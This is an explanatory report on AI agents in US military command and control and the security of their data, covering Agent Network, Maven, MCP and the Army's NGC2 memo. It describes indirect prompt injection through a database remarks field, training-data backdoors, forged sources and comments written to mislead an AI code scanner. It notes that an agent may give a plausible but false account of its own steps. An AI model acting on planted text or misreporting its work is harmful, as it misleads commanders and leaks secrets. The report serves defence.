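# AI agents in military command and control and the security of their data

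## What AI agents do in command and control, and how their data can be corrupted

Command and control is the exercise of a commander's authority over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and communications used to do so. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) defines it more simply as how a military makes operational decisions. Command means setting the intent, and control means adjusting the arrangements as the situation changes. For example, a general commands by ordering a brigade to hold a bridge, and staff officers control by moving a company from one bank to the other when the enemy shifts.

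Staffs do this work from a common operating picture, a shared display of where forces are and what is happening. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012) set out how US headquarters build one. Each headquarters reports "tracks", which are single things such as an aircraft, a ship or the location of a transmitter. A higher headquarters merges the tracks, and a data cell settles conflicts between reports.

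Software has helped with all this for decades, and AI now does more of it. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describe the United States, Russia, China and Israel as adopting AI systems that support military decisions. Some of the newest are AI agents, among them Agent Network, the Pentagon's agents for scanning intelligence. (The Pentagon here means the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War.)

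An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing which sources to query and which tools to use. Older decision-support software displays the feeds and runs the calculations that its designers set up, and a person decides what to look up next. A simple chatbot answers a question and stops. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from single-answer models by their persistent goals and their actions on outside systems.

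In the bridge example, a dashboard shows whatever the sensors there send. A chatbot can explain how far a certain missile flies. An agent whose goal is to keep the commander informed about threats to the bridge will search the drone reports, notice a gap, request radar data to fill it and draft a warning. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) adds that such agents can switch to another sensor when one degrades and remember which sensors worked well in which conditions. The distinction is less clear in practice. Many military tools sold as "AI" are little more than search engines that write summaries, according to an article in Small Wars Journal.

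Agents often work in groups. An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. A data channel is any path that carries information to an agent, between agents or from an agent to a user. Examples include sensor links, databases, documents, messages, an agent's memory and connections to tools. Adding agents adds channels, and information can be corrupted in any of them.

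### One report on its way to a commander

In a hypothetical example, a drone films a large vehicle beside a bridge at 06:10, and recognition software labels it "probable missile launcher". A radio link carries the sighting to a database. A search agent retrieves it, a summary agent condenses it, and an orchestrator combines it with other reports. At 07:00 the commander sees an option on a screen.

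The observation itself can be misleading. The vehicle may be a crane lorry with its boom folded, or a decoy that the enemy parked there for the drone to find. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* lists blinding or spoofing sensors among the ways to attack military AI, and an enemy can do either without breaking into a computer.

An intruder on the radio link can alter the message, for example by reporting the vehicle a kilometre north of its true position. Someone who only listens learns what the drone saw and where it was looking. Jamming blocks the message, and the loss is easy to miss because a map with no reports looks much like a map of a quiet road.

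In the database, the record has a source, a time, a place and a field for remarks. An intruder who can write to the database can forge the source and file an invented sighting under the drone unit's name. A record that was accurate when filed can also become outdated, for example if the vehicle drives off at 06:40 and nobody updates the entry. Military staffs knew this problem long before AI. A sample message in the Joint Chiefs' instruction calls for air tracks to be updated every three minutes and deleted after one hour, and for surface tracks to be updated every fifteen minutes and deleted after 24 hours. An agent that ignores the time field defeats the purpose of these rules.

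The remarks field poses a risk that older software mostly lacked. A conventional database program only stores a remark as text, but an agent built on a language model reads it and may act on it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, so that the agent acts on it against its user's wishes. Planted text could steer the search agent away from other reports or get it to send information out. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that let a crafted email expose sensitive data without any click by the user. Microsoft has since patched it.

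Next, an agent summarizes the record, which held one sighting, at 06:10, of a *probable* launcher. The agent writes "missile launcher at bridge". It may also invent a detail, such as a second vehicle. Both errors can occur without enemy interference. *LProp* (2026) warns that when a handoff keeps a result but drops its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise.

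Checking only the final output of a chain of agents can miss most errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) covers chains of agents doing financial analysis, where each agent received only the previous agent's text, without sources or confidence scores. A final check reduced the share of errors that survived only from 60.7% to 58.4%, because earlier rewriting had destroyed the information the checker needed. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that most of the information lost between agents disappeared when they summarised summaries. Writing each summary from the original record prevented that loss.

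Errors can also shrink as they pass along a chain. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents saw a slanted set of social media comments. When only the first agent saw the comments, the shift in opinion shrank by 54% over two handoffs, because each later agent worked from its own evidence and discounted the view it inherited. When every agent saw them, more of the shift lasted. Access to evidence therefore helps later agents as long as the evidence is clean. All these experiments used civilian material, so the percentages may not carry over to a military headquarters, but it would probably still help there to send each agent the record along with the summary.

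The orchestrator now combines the launcher summary with a radio intercept and a report from a neighbouring headquarters. Nobody knows that the neighbour's report is a copy of the same drone sighting that the summary describes. Without provenance, the record of where information came from and what happened to it on the way, one sighting looks like two sources that agree. The orchestrator may also leak information outside its compartment without any intruder, by including a detail from the secret intercept in an option that goes to a wide audience.

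At 07:00 the screen shows a launcher confirmed at the bridge and recommends either a strike or holding the supply column. It does not show that both the confirmation and the recommendation are based on a single uncertain observation made fifty minutes earlier.

### Five properties of secure data

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, defines data security as protection from unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification and destruction. Commanders can usefully distinguish five properties of a report, since a report can have four of them and still mislead.

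| Property | Meaning | Failure in the launcher report | Effect on the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people and software can read the information | An enemy listens to the link; the orchestrator leaks the intercept | The enemy learns what the commander knows, and perhaps how |
| Integrity | Nobody and nothing has changed the information unexpectedly | An intruder moves the location; planted text enters the remarks; the summary drops "probable" or invents a vehicle | The commander acts on something no observer reported |
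| Availability | The information arrives when the commander needs it | Jamming cuts the link | Silence passes for safety |
| Authenticity | The information comes from the source it names | A forger files a sighting under the drone unit's name | An impostor borrows the trust that a real unit earned |
| Freshness | The information is recent enough for the decision | The vehicle left at 06:40 and the record stayed | The commander strikes, or avoids, an empty place |

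The properties need different protections. NSA recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the data, to reveal changes in storage or transit. A hash alone does not prove who wrote a message, so NSA also recommends digital signatures. A signature does not prove that a message is new, because yesterday's genuine report still carries a valid signature if it is sent again today. To prevent leaks, NSA advises encryption, access controls and, in general, classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. This last rule would have kept the intercept inside its compartment, but fewer people would have seen the warning.

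The false observation fits none of the five rows. The drone did film the decoy, so its report of a launcher at the bridge can be secret, unaltered, punctual, properly signed and only minutes old, yet still be false. NSA acknowledges that content credentials, the signed labels that record where a picture came from and who edited it, cannot show on their own whether the content is true. To find out, a commander needs a second, independent look at the bridge.

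### Poisoned training, false input and unprompted error

Writers on military AI often use "data poisoning" for any bad data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, for instance, applies it to information used to train, improve and operate a model. This broad usage doesn't distinguish corrupted training data from corrupted operating data, and what a defender should do next depends on which it is.

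Data poisoning, in the narrower sense, means deliberately corrupting the data a model trains on so that the model behaves wrongly. For example, an enemy could slip doctored pictures into the training set of the drone's recognition software so that it learns to call any vehicle with a certain marking harmless. Hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present, is called a backdoor. Every unit that installs the model also gets the backdoor. Cleaning the database will not remove it, so the defender has to repair or replace the model.

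False input is false data given to a finished system, such as the forged sighting or the decoy. The model may be working as its makers intended. The defender has to find the bad record, remove it and trace which summaries and options were based on it.

Unprompted error involves no enemy action. The software mistakes a crane lorry for a launcher, or the summary agent leaves out a word. Conditions can also change until the incoming data no longer resemble the training data, as when snow covers vehicles that the software learned to recognise in summer. Engineers call this data drift, and the NSA treats it separately from malicious modification. Better testing and fresh training data help with unprompted errors, while looking for intruders would waste time.

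All three can put the same sentence on the commander's screen. The Atlantic Council expects the growing complexity of military AI to make foreign interference hard to tell from system failure. An obvious test is to give the same model a record known to be good, but one correct answer is only weak evidence that the original record was at fault. A backdoored model also behaves normally when its trigger is absent, and agents can answer differently on repeated runs.

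An agent that stores the forged sighting in memory will repeat it next week, and may seem to have a faulty model even though nobody retrained it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical ship's officer who comes on watch and inherits an agent's picture of the sea. That picture mixes the agent's earlier inferences with real observations, and the officer cannot tell them apart.

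### Why choosing sources gives an agent power

Military plans for agents usually leave the final decision to a human. Even if the commander at the bridge approves or rejects every action, and no agent can fire, move or order anything, the agents still have some influence over what happens.

In the crane lorry example, an engineer unit had logged the lorry's arrival for repairs the evening before. The search agent queried the drone reports and the intercepts, but not the engineers' log. The commander could then freely choose between striking and holding the column, but had no reason to suspect that both options were mistaken. Richard and colleagues explain the principle in terms of decision rights, meaning who decides what. They say that choosing the sources determines what information is available for command reasoning, so an agent that chooses them has taken over part of the decision. They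 add that this often happens without the organisation explicitly choosing it.

This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that users formally "in the loop" often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure. But even a commander who doubted everything on the screen would still know nothing about the engineers' log.

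There is some evidence that agents favour some sources over others. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models as agents that searched for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They examined pairs of results in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a source the model favoured and the better item from one it disfavoured, the agent chose the worse item in a median of 68% of cases. When the sources were reversed, the figure was 2%. Agents were also more likely to choose the same item when it carried a favoured source's name.

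That last result should worry anyone who guards a military database, since it gives a forger a reason to choose carefully which source to impersonate. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust*, raise the same risk after finding strong source preferences in several of the 12 models they tested. Telling models to ignore the source was largely ineffective in their experiments, whereas Song and colleagues had some success with a prompt aimed at the model's preconceptions. Neither team tested sensors or intelligence feeds, so we don't know whether an agent would favour one service's reports over another's in the same way. A defence ministry could test this fairly cheaply.

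Human staffs have always chosen what the commander sees, and they leave things out too. But a commander knows the intelligence officer, learns that officer's habits over months and can ask what is missing from the briefing. To judge an agent in the same way, the staff needs a log of the sources the agent queried and skipped, and someone with time to read it before the 07:00 briefing.

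## Agent Network, the Pentagon's agents for scanning intelligence

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's press release announcing the programme, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". In the bridge example, software like this would handle every step between the database and the commander's screen.

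The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the Pentagon's main AI programmes, leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European regional commands. In May the office's head, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee that European Command was also developing agents with his office (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). That command had already replaced its old common operating picture, the staff's shared display, with a platform built on the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI tool for command and control. If agents there gain permission to write to the shared display, one bad record could mislead the whole staff at once.

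Agent Network is one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. Its scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026), where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wanted users to first demonstrate each project within six months, by 9 July. The Pentagon launched Agent Network two weeks before that deadline but reported no results from a demonstration.

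The Pentagon promised that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The agents can still influence those decisions through the sources they choose. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reported that officials expect early uses to include "predictive targeting".

### Palantir and Lumbra

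Agent Network builds on technology from two companies that the Pentagon named. One of them, Palantir, makes Maven, which gathers data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result.

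Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official told Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Staffs no longer have to switch between screens, but they may have fewer separate systems to check a doubtful report against.

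The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said in March that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, according to an article that SoylentNews reposted. If it did, Agent Network's agents could be summarising reports that no person had read.

Lumbra, a start-up founded in 2025 by a former CIA officer and a former special forces officer, supplies the orchestration software. By the company's account, reported in *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026), one part of the platform traces every claim an agent makes to the primary data behind it, another links findings across datasets and attaches sensitivity tags, and a third tests agents before use and monitors them afterwards.

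If this works as Lumbra describes, it would fix several faults in the launcher report. A staff officer could trace "missile launcher at bridge" to the drone record and see that the word "probable" had been left out, or notice that two reports came from one sighting. Sensitivity tags could keep the secret intercept out of a widely shared option. But tracing would not expose a decoy or reveal the engineers' log, which the agent never opened.

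The Pentagon has not said whose AI models the agents use. In May it made agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to use their AI on classified networks, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Any of these companies might supply the agents' models.

### How one protocol connects agents to many sources

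The Pentagon has not explained how Agent Network reaches the systems it scans. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to US forces, has said more about its own plans. Its chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, said in DefenseScoop's *DIA's artificial intelligence chief envisions 'agent-to-agents' interactions that support military operations* that the agency was preparing a Model Context Protocol service as "a more universal way" to reach intelligence data.

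The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI software to outside data and tools. Without a standard, programmers may have to write a separate connector for each pairing of agent and database, so ten agents and twenty databases could need 200 connectors. With MCP, they need only one for each agent and one for each database, or 30 in total.

Suppose a headquarters puts its drone sightings behind MCP. The connection then works roughly like this:

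1. Programmers place a small program, called an MCP server, in front of the database.
2. The agent's software connects and asks the server what it offers. The server returns a list of "tools", each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One tool might search sightings by place and time.
3. The AI model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the bridge and the past hour.
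4. The server runs the search and returns the records. The model reads them and decides what to do next.

If the headquarters then connects a server for the engineers' log, the agent can discover that source too without being rewritten, and might learn from it that the "launcher" is a crane lorry.

But anyone who steals the agent's credentials or steers it with planted text now has access to two sources. The model uses the tool descriptions to choose a source, so an intruder who can edit a description can influence that choice. A flaw in widely shared server software could also expose many databases at once.

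A common connection also helps security, because defenders can inspect and patch one kind of connection more easily than 200 homemade ones, some of which nobody may remember. However, the people who run each MCP server still have to decide which records an agent should see, so security depends heavily on access control and logging.

DIA plans to pair agents with legacy data before trying mission-specific uses, according to *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026). That order seems sensible, although old records can still contain valuable secrets. Kinney expects agents for intelligence collection, operations, logistics and planning to communicate with one another eventually, which would create a new data channel between each pair. For irreversible actions such as firing weapons, he always wants a human "in the loop", who must approve the action. For other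 actions, he would accept a human "on the loop", who supervises.

The security work is less advanced. Kinney said his team still had to work with the agency's information office on zero trust, a design that checks every access request, even from inside the network. GovCIO Media's *DIA Outlines 6 Tech Priorities for Machine-Speed Intelligence* reports that DIA's director listed mature zero trust and common metadata standards among the agency's needs. Metadata are the labels that show when and where a record originated. If two databases label time differently, an agent could mistake the time a clerk filed a drone's sighting for the time the drone made it.

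It is unclear whether Agent Network will use DIA's service. The strongest hint of a link to MCP is Lumbra's job advertisement for an *Applied AI Engineer, Core Platform*, who would build MCP servers over internal data sources and add detailed provenance labels. This shows that a supplier works with MCP, but the Pentagon may have chosen another way to connect this project's agents to data. One candidate is the War Data Platform, which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office says provides standardised data access for AI agents across the Pentagon.

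### The case for speed

Hegseth's strategy treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It tells the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Stanley made a similar argument in September, when he called the way the Pentagon has always worked "the most risky course of action".

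The argument extends to data. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a January speech in which Hegseth complained that too much military data was "stranded" in separate programmes, where operators and engineers could not see it. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," he said.

Under the strategy memo, the armed services and other Pentagon bodies had 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data at every classification level and of the ways to access it. Stanley's office may order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days.

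Officials point to the war with Iran as evidence. In AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, Stanley said Army doctrine expects one fire support cell to handle 13 or 14 targets a day, whereas US forces handled "more than 1,000 a day", or 13,000 in 38 days. That total averages about 340 a day, which is still large, but Stanley was comparing one cell with a whole campaign. The count also does not show how many of the targets were correct. US forces struck them before the Pentagon launched Agent Network, so the figures are evidence about Maven and the people using it.

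The case for sharing data is stronger. In the bridge example, a commander who cannot see the engineers' log could strike a repair crew, even without an intruder. But separate databases also limit how much one intruder can steal. As a safeguard, the memo restricts data to cleared users with a valid purpose. That rule is clear enough for a person, but it leaves open whether an agent counts as a user, and whose clearance it has when it works for several people at once.

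The strategy also conflicts with the launch promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Hegseth's memo lists obstacles in testing and security approval among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The memo's metrics cover deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but not data security. Hegseth also wants new AI models in service within 30 days of public release, so a test result could soon describe a model the agents no longer use. According to the article on SoylentNews, the Brennan Center for Justice found that Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office.

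### Keeping count of the agents

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quoted an unnamed Pentagon intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents. The official also said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and, in the reporter's paraphrase, that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The official does not work directly on Agent Network and was commenting on Pentagon agents in general.

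Staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks with a Google tool on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). They used the agents in about 180,000 sessions a week, fewer than two per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, many of the others must be idle. An idle agent may keep the access its maker gave it, even after the maker moves to another post.

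Even the total number of agents is uncertain. A month after officials counted 103,000, Stanley told Congress that the portal had deployed "over 60,000". He may have left out drafts or deleted agents, but he did not explain the difference. A useful inventory would also need to record each agent's owner and purpose, the sources it can access, the model it runs on and a date for removing it.

Officials answer that the agents on GenAI.mil have formal security approval for unclassified work and operate within defined boundaries. This approval probably covers the platform and its controls, because nobody could have examined 103,000 agents one by one in five weeks.

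Agent Network might be easier to govern. MeriTalk reported that officials want to offer agents through one common network so that units don't have to build their own, and Lumbra's monitoring could help keep the list of agents current. The security official's warning applies less if only a central team can add agents. If every headquarters can, Agent Network could have the same problem as GenAI.mil, but with classified data.

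### What the public record leaves out

Official documents show who leads Agent Network, which commands take part and which two companies' technology it builds on. Maven's wide use is also well documented, though mostly by officials who promote it. The agents' speed, the quality of their options, the testing and most of DIA's service have so far only been announced.

Little news about Agent Network has followed the launch. Lumbra announced $25 million in new investment on 10 November, but Wheatley's report on the funding contains no test results from the programme. In mid-August, DIA was in the middle of a 90-day push to build its AI platform, which should have ended by mid-November if it kept to schedule.

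To judge how secure the data is, an outsider would need to know:

- which systems the agents read, and whether they can change records in any of them;
- whether an agent uses its own permissions or those of the person it serves;
- how it keeps secret material out of options meant for a wider audience;
- whether commanders can see the original records, their age and the sources the agent skipped;
- who may add, change or switch off an agent, and who keeps the inventory;
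- who tested the agents, whether the testers fed them false data, and how often the agents passed it on.

The Pentagon has good reason to keep some of this secret. A list of sources, for example, would help an enemy decide which one to impersonate. But the Pentagon could disclose whose permissions the agents use and whether independent testers tried to deceive them, since neither would help an enemy much. It could give Congress the rest in a closed hearing.

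## The security flaws in the US Army's command network prototype

Outsiders know more about the security of another American system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), because someone leaked an internal Army assessment of it. The US Army is building this network to replace its separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with one shared pool of data. In July 2025 the Army agreed to pay a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, $99.6 million over 11 months for a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Anduril's partners included Microsoft and Palantir, the maker of Maven.

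*Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes NGC2 as having four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, the infrastructure layer consists of computers and storage, the data layer gives every application a common source of information, and the application layer is the software soldiers use. In the bridge example, the drone sighting and the engineers' log would both be in the data layer, so one search could find them. An intruder could run the same search unless something in the data layer checked who was asking.

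### The memo of 5 September 2025

Seven weeks after the Army announced the award, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo that found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" in the prototype. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. Chiulli was also the prototype's authorising official, who judges whether a system is safe enough to run on the Army's network. Breaking Defense obtained the memo and published its report on 1 October. Pomerleau quotes the finding in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

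The memo made three complaints, which Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, sets out in more detail:

- The Army could not control who saw what. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever that person's clearance or job.
- It could not see what users were doing, because the system kept no log of their actions.
- It could not verify that the software was secure. NGC2 hosted applications from other companies that the Army had never assessed. One contained 25 high-severity flaws, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessment.

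The last figure may be less serious than it sounds. Scanning tools flag many weaknesses that turn out to be harmless or out of an attacker's reach, so a count of unassessed flaws mostly measures how much reviewing is left to do.

The first two complaints are more serious, especially together, because someone who stole one soldier's password could have read everything on the system, and no log would have shown it. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access" and concluded that the Army must treat the system as "very high risk". He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

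### What the Army and the companies replied

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. The Army largely agreed. Its chief information officer at the time, Leonel Garciga, said the security process had let his staff "quickly identify" the problems and help the vendor reduce them (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). On 3 October he told Reuters he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, Army officials also said their fixes let the first field exercise, Ivy Sting, go ahead on 15 September without delay.

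In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, explained that "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had", referring to the company's software platform. He also accused the leakers of bad faith. His explanation makes a ten-day repair believable, since that could be enough time to switch on access controls, though it is very little time to build them. But Luckey was also conceding that the first prototype ran without those features.

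Palantir answered that "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Even if that is true, the memo could still be right, because Chiulli's first two complaints were about how the combined system controlled and recorded access. A system can fail at both even if each company's component has no known flaw.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo's existence. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, and asked officials to raise such concerns in discussion. A discussion may well get a fault fixed sooner, but it leaves no written record for the next official to check when the Army wants to send the same software to another division.

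Some of the work was still unfinished after these replies. At an Army conference that October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said the Army still wanted to achieve fine-grained access control and data labelling, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The U.S. Army's *Accelerating Transformation* also lists software security and data access control among the concerns people on the programme were working on. So the Army may have closed the worst gaps in September 2025 without yet having the controls it wanted.

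### From one division to whole corps

NGC2 has since grown quickly. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used it in an exercise that included cyber and electromagnetic attacks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In June the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, with Palantir and a third company, Raft. In July, after a large exercise in the Mojave Desert, the Army declared the network ready to spread across the force. The 4th Infantry Division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called it "functional but not optimized" in DVIDS's *Army leaders*. In October Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with I Corps in the Pacific, according to Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

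The best public account of security at this stage is Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. By then NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials said that every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers used it, and that scanning continued afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked into it. This is a real improvement on a system with no log, because software needs a record of behaviour to detect anything unusual. Axios does not report what the investigators found.

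Chiulli, now the Army's acting chief information officer, is also addressing his third complaint. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes his project, which lets companies submit code to an isolated environment where AI checks it. Officials planned to start it on 23 October 2026 and want approval to take minutes instead of months. Chiulli argues that vendors' code will arrive one way or another, and that the Army should at least see how. This is sensible, but the AI scanner can miss flaws, and a dishonest vendor could write comments in the code to mislead it, so the Army will still need to monitor applications after they pass.

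The evidence that the Army fixed the flaws described in the memo comes almost entirely from the Army and Anduril, without confirmation from anyone outside the programme. GAO audited NGC2's cost and schedule, and found that the Army had neither a full cost estimate nor a list of which units would get the network in which year. The audit's only hint about security is that the Army's own evaluators, after an exercise in January and February 2026, left a review of system vulnerabilities to future tests.

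### How the same flaws grow when an agent is the user

The Army says NGC2 includes AI and machine-learning tools, but public information does not make clear whether any of them are agents. The memo concerned human users, but its three complaints would matter more if NGC2 used agents like those in Agent Network.

Open access is riskier with an AI agent than with a person, whose limited time and curiosity partly make up for missing access controls. A clerk who can open every file will open few of them, because reading 1,000 reports at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours and most people have other work. An agent can search them all in minutes, and will do so whenever a question seems to call for it. This can expose secrets even when nobody means any harm. For example, if a supply officer asks when the fuel will arrive, the agent might find the answer in a secret plan for a night crossing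 and include the plan in its reply.

Missing logs are also a bigger problem with AI agents than with human staff. If a staff officer misreads a report, colleagues can ask which one, but an agent may have queried thirty sources, dropped twenty and merged the rest. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for a log, because a language model can write a plausible but wrong account of its steps. Without a log, staff who discovered one forged sighting would have to distrust everything the agent had produced since that sighting arrived.

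Flaws in third-party applications also spread further when an agent uses the applications as tools. Suppose an intruder can take over a weather application. Used alone, the application can give soldiers a wrong forecast. If an agent uses it as a tool, the intruder can also feed text to the agent, which has access to the artillery plans. In effect, the weakest application the agent uses gains the agent's wider access. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem and described it in ordinary programs in the 1980s.

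### Deciding who may see each record

Zero trust, the design that checks every access request, is the Pentagon's chosen remedy for open access. Suppose an agent working for an intelligence officer requests the secret radio intercept about the bridge. The check would run roughly like this:

1. The agent's software sends the request, with proof of which officer it is working for.
2. A gateway in front of the data holds the request and asks a policy service for a decision.
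3. The policy service looks up facts about the officer (clearance, nationality, present assignment), about the device, and about the intercept (classification, which countries may see it, which operation it belongs to).
4. It compares these facts with a written rule. For example, the rule might require secret clearance, a permitted nationality and assignment to the bridge operation.
5. The gateway releases or refuses the intercept and logs the decision.

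The next request goes through the same steps, so permission to read one intercept does not open the others.

Engineers call these facts attributes, and they call the method attribute-based access control. An older method, role-based access control, grants access by job, so that every intelligence officer can read all the intelligence reports. Attributes allow narrower rules. NSA's *User Pillar*, guidance on managing users under zero trust, recommends combining the two methods so that an organisation can set policy centrally and enforce it consistently across systems. Agents complicate the third step, because the policy service has to decide whether to consider the officer's attributes, the agent's, or both.

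The method depends on accurate facts, but the records may still show an officer's old post a week after a transfer. Units also have to be able to reach the policy service. That is hard to guarantee in I Corps, whose units may be thousands of miles apart with what Anduril calls "disrupted and intermittent communications". A cut-off unit can use a local copy of the rules, but the copy will gradually go out of date. If the unit refuses every request it can't verify, it may withhold the warning about the launcher from the people at the bridge.

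Checking all this across the Pentagon takes a lot of work. The Pentagon's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) matches security controls to each capability that zero trust requires, and the deadline is fiscal year 2027. The Army has tried using AI agents for the paperwork. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* describes one agent that checks whether a system complies and a second that looks for the specific gaps. In a pilot on a food management system, the tool did in about five minutes what takes a human expert a week, and was 89% accurate. That is useful for a first pass, but on a network that carries fire missions, someone would still have to find the errors.

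### Binding labels to data

Attribute rules depend on accurate data labels. If the intercept's classification is stored in an ordinary database field, an intruder who can edit that field can change "secret" to "unclassified", and the policy service will then correctly apply its rule to a false label.

NATO has two standards for this problem. STANAG 4774 defines a common format for confidentiality labels, so that a Polish system can read a label that an American one wrote. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind a label to the data it describes. The binding can be cryptographic, in which case the sender's software computes a hash of the intercept and signs the hash and label together. The receiver's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the intercept, changed the label or moved the label to a different file.

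An agent's summary breaks this chain because it is new text with a new hash, which the old label and signature don't match. Software has to choose a new label and sign it. If the agent chooses the label, one mistake can leak data under an official-looking signature. It would be safer for a separate program to assign the label based on the records the agent used. That program would need a reliable list of those records, which is another reason to keep logs.

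### Signatures, logs and filters

The same mathematics protects messages. A drone unit signs its sighting with a private key that only its equipment holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the source. The unit also includes the time and a running number in the signed part, so the receiver can detect old reports that someone sends again. If message 412 arrives twice, the receiver discards the second copy. If 413 never arrives, the receiver knows that something is missing, which helps it distinguish a jammed link from a road with no traffic. A captured radio may still contain a valid key, so headquarters must be able to cancel keys quickly.

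Logs need protection because a competent intruder will try to edit them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If an intruder deletes entry 102, which shows that an agent read an intercept, the hash in entry 103 no longer matches the entry before it. An intruder with full control of the log could recompute every later hash, so defenders regularly copy the latest one to a separate machine. These measures reveal deletions but don't prevent them, and they can't reveal events the system never recorded. A useful entry for an agent would include the person it served, the model version, the query and the records returned. The gateway should write the entry, because an intruder who controlled the agent could falsify any entries the agent wrote itself.

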